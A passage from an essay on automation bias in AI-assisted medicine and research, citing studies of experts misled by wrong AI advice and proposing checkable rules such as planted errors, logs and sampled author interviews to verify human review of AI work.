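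| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, which had only five members, was wrong more often than right when the suggestion misled them.

Newer experiments find smaller effects that are still large enough to matter. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, while those whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 85%. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked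 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. Making an estimate before seeing the advice may have protected the experts, though their task is too different from the radiologists' for a direct comparison.

These were quick judgments with a known right answer. A researcher signing off an analysis usually has more time, but also much more to read and no known answer to check it against. Kretschmer's experience suggests that research has the same problem. Experts gave one SODA submission positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that AI had written all of it and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past referees.

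An institution can plant errors to test whether the people who sign off on results are checking them. Suppose a laboratory slips five wrong results into the analyses that a researcher has to approve over a year. A researcher who catches 95% of errors will find all five about 77% of the time, compared with about 3% for one who catches half. The laboratory has to tell people in advance that it does this, and remove the errors before anything depends on them.

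How often people reject AI's work is weaker evidence, but it takes no extra effort to collect. The reviewers on the urban heat study corrected AI often enough to show that they were reading its work. If they had approved everything, the system might have been excellent or they might not have been looking, and only planted errors could show which.

### What makes a rule checkable

| Rule | What someone can check | What the rule-maker has to provide |
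|---|---|---|
| Referees may not use AI | Copied output, with a trap | Clear agreement beforehand, and a person to inspect each case |
| Researchers may use only approved AI systems | The approved system's logs | A system good enough that people don't turn to private accounts |
| A person must approve AI's work | A dated judgment from before the person saw AI's answer; planted errors | Access to code and logs, time to read them, and the power to refuse |
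| Authors must disclose AI use | The statement, against the project's logs | A statement from everyone, and no penalty for an honest one |
| Authors must understand their results | Their answers to live questions | Few enough works to ask about, and questioners who know the field |
| Each author may submit at most five papers | The number of papers | Authors' real names |
| A person must have thought of the question | Almost nothing | A different rule, such as requiring a named person to defend the question |

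Most of these checks work on a random sample, which makes them practical. If STOC questioned authors by video call about 5% of its submissions, it would hold about 83 calls. With two reviewers on each half-hour call, that would take 83 hours of reviewers' time, about an eighth of what it takes to watch every video once. An author with five papers would have a 23% chance of at least one call. Questioning authors about 20% of submissions would raise that chance to 67% and take about 333 hours, less than half the time needed for the videos.
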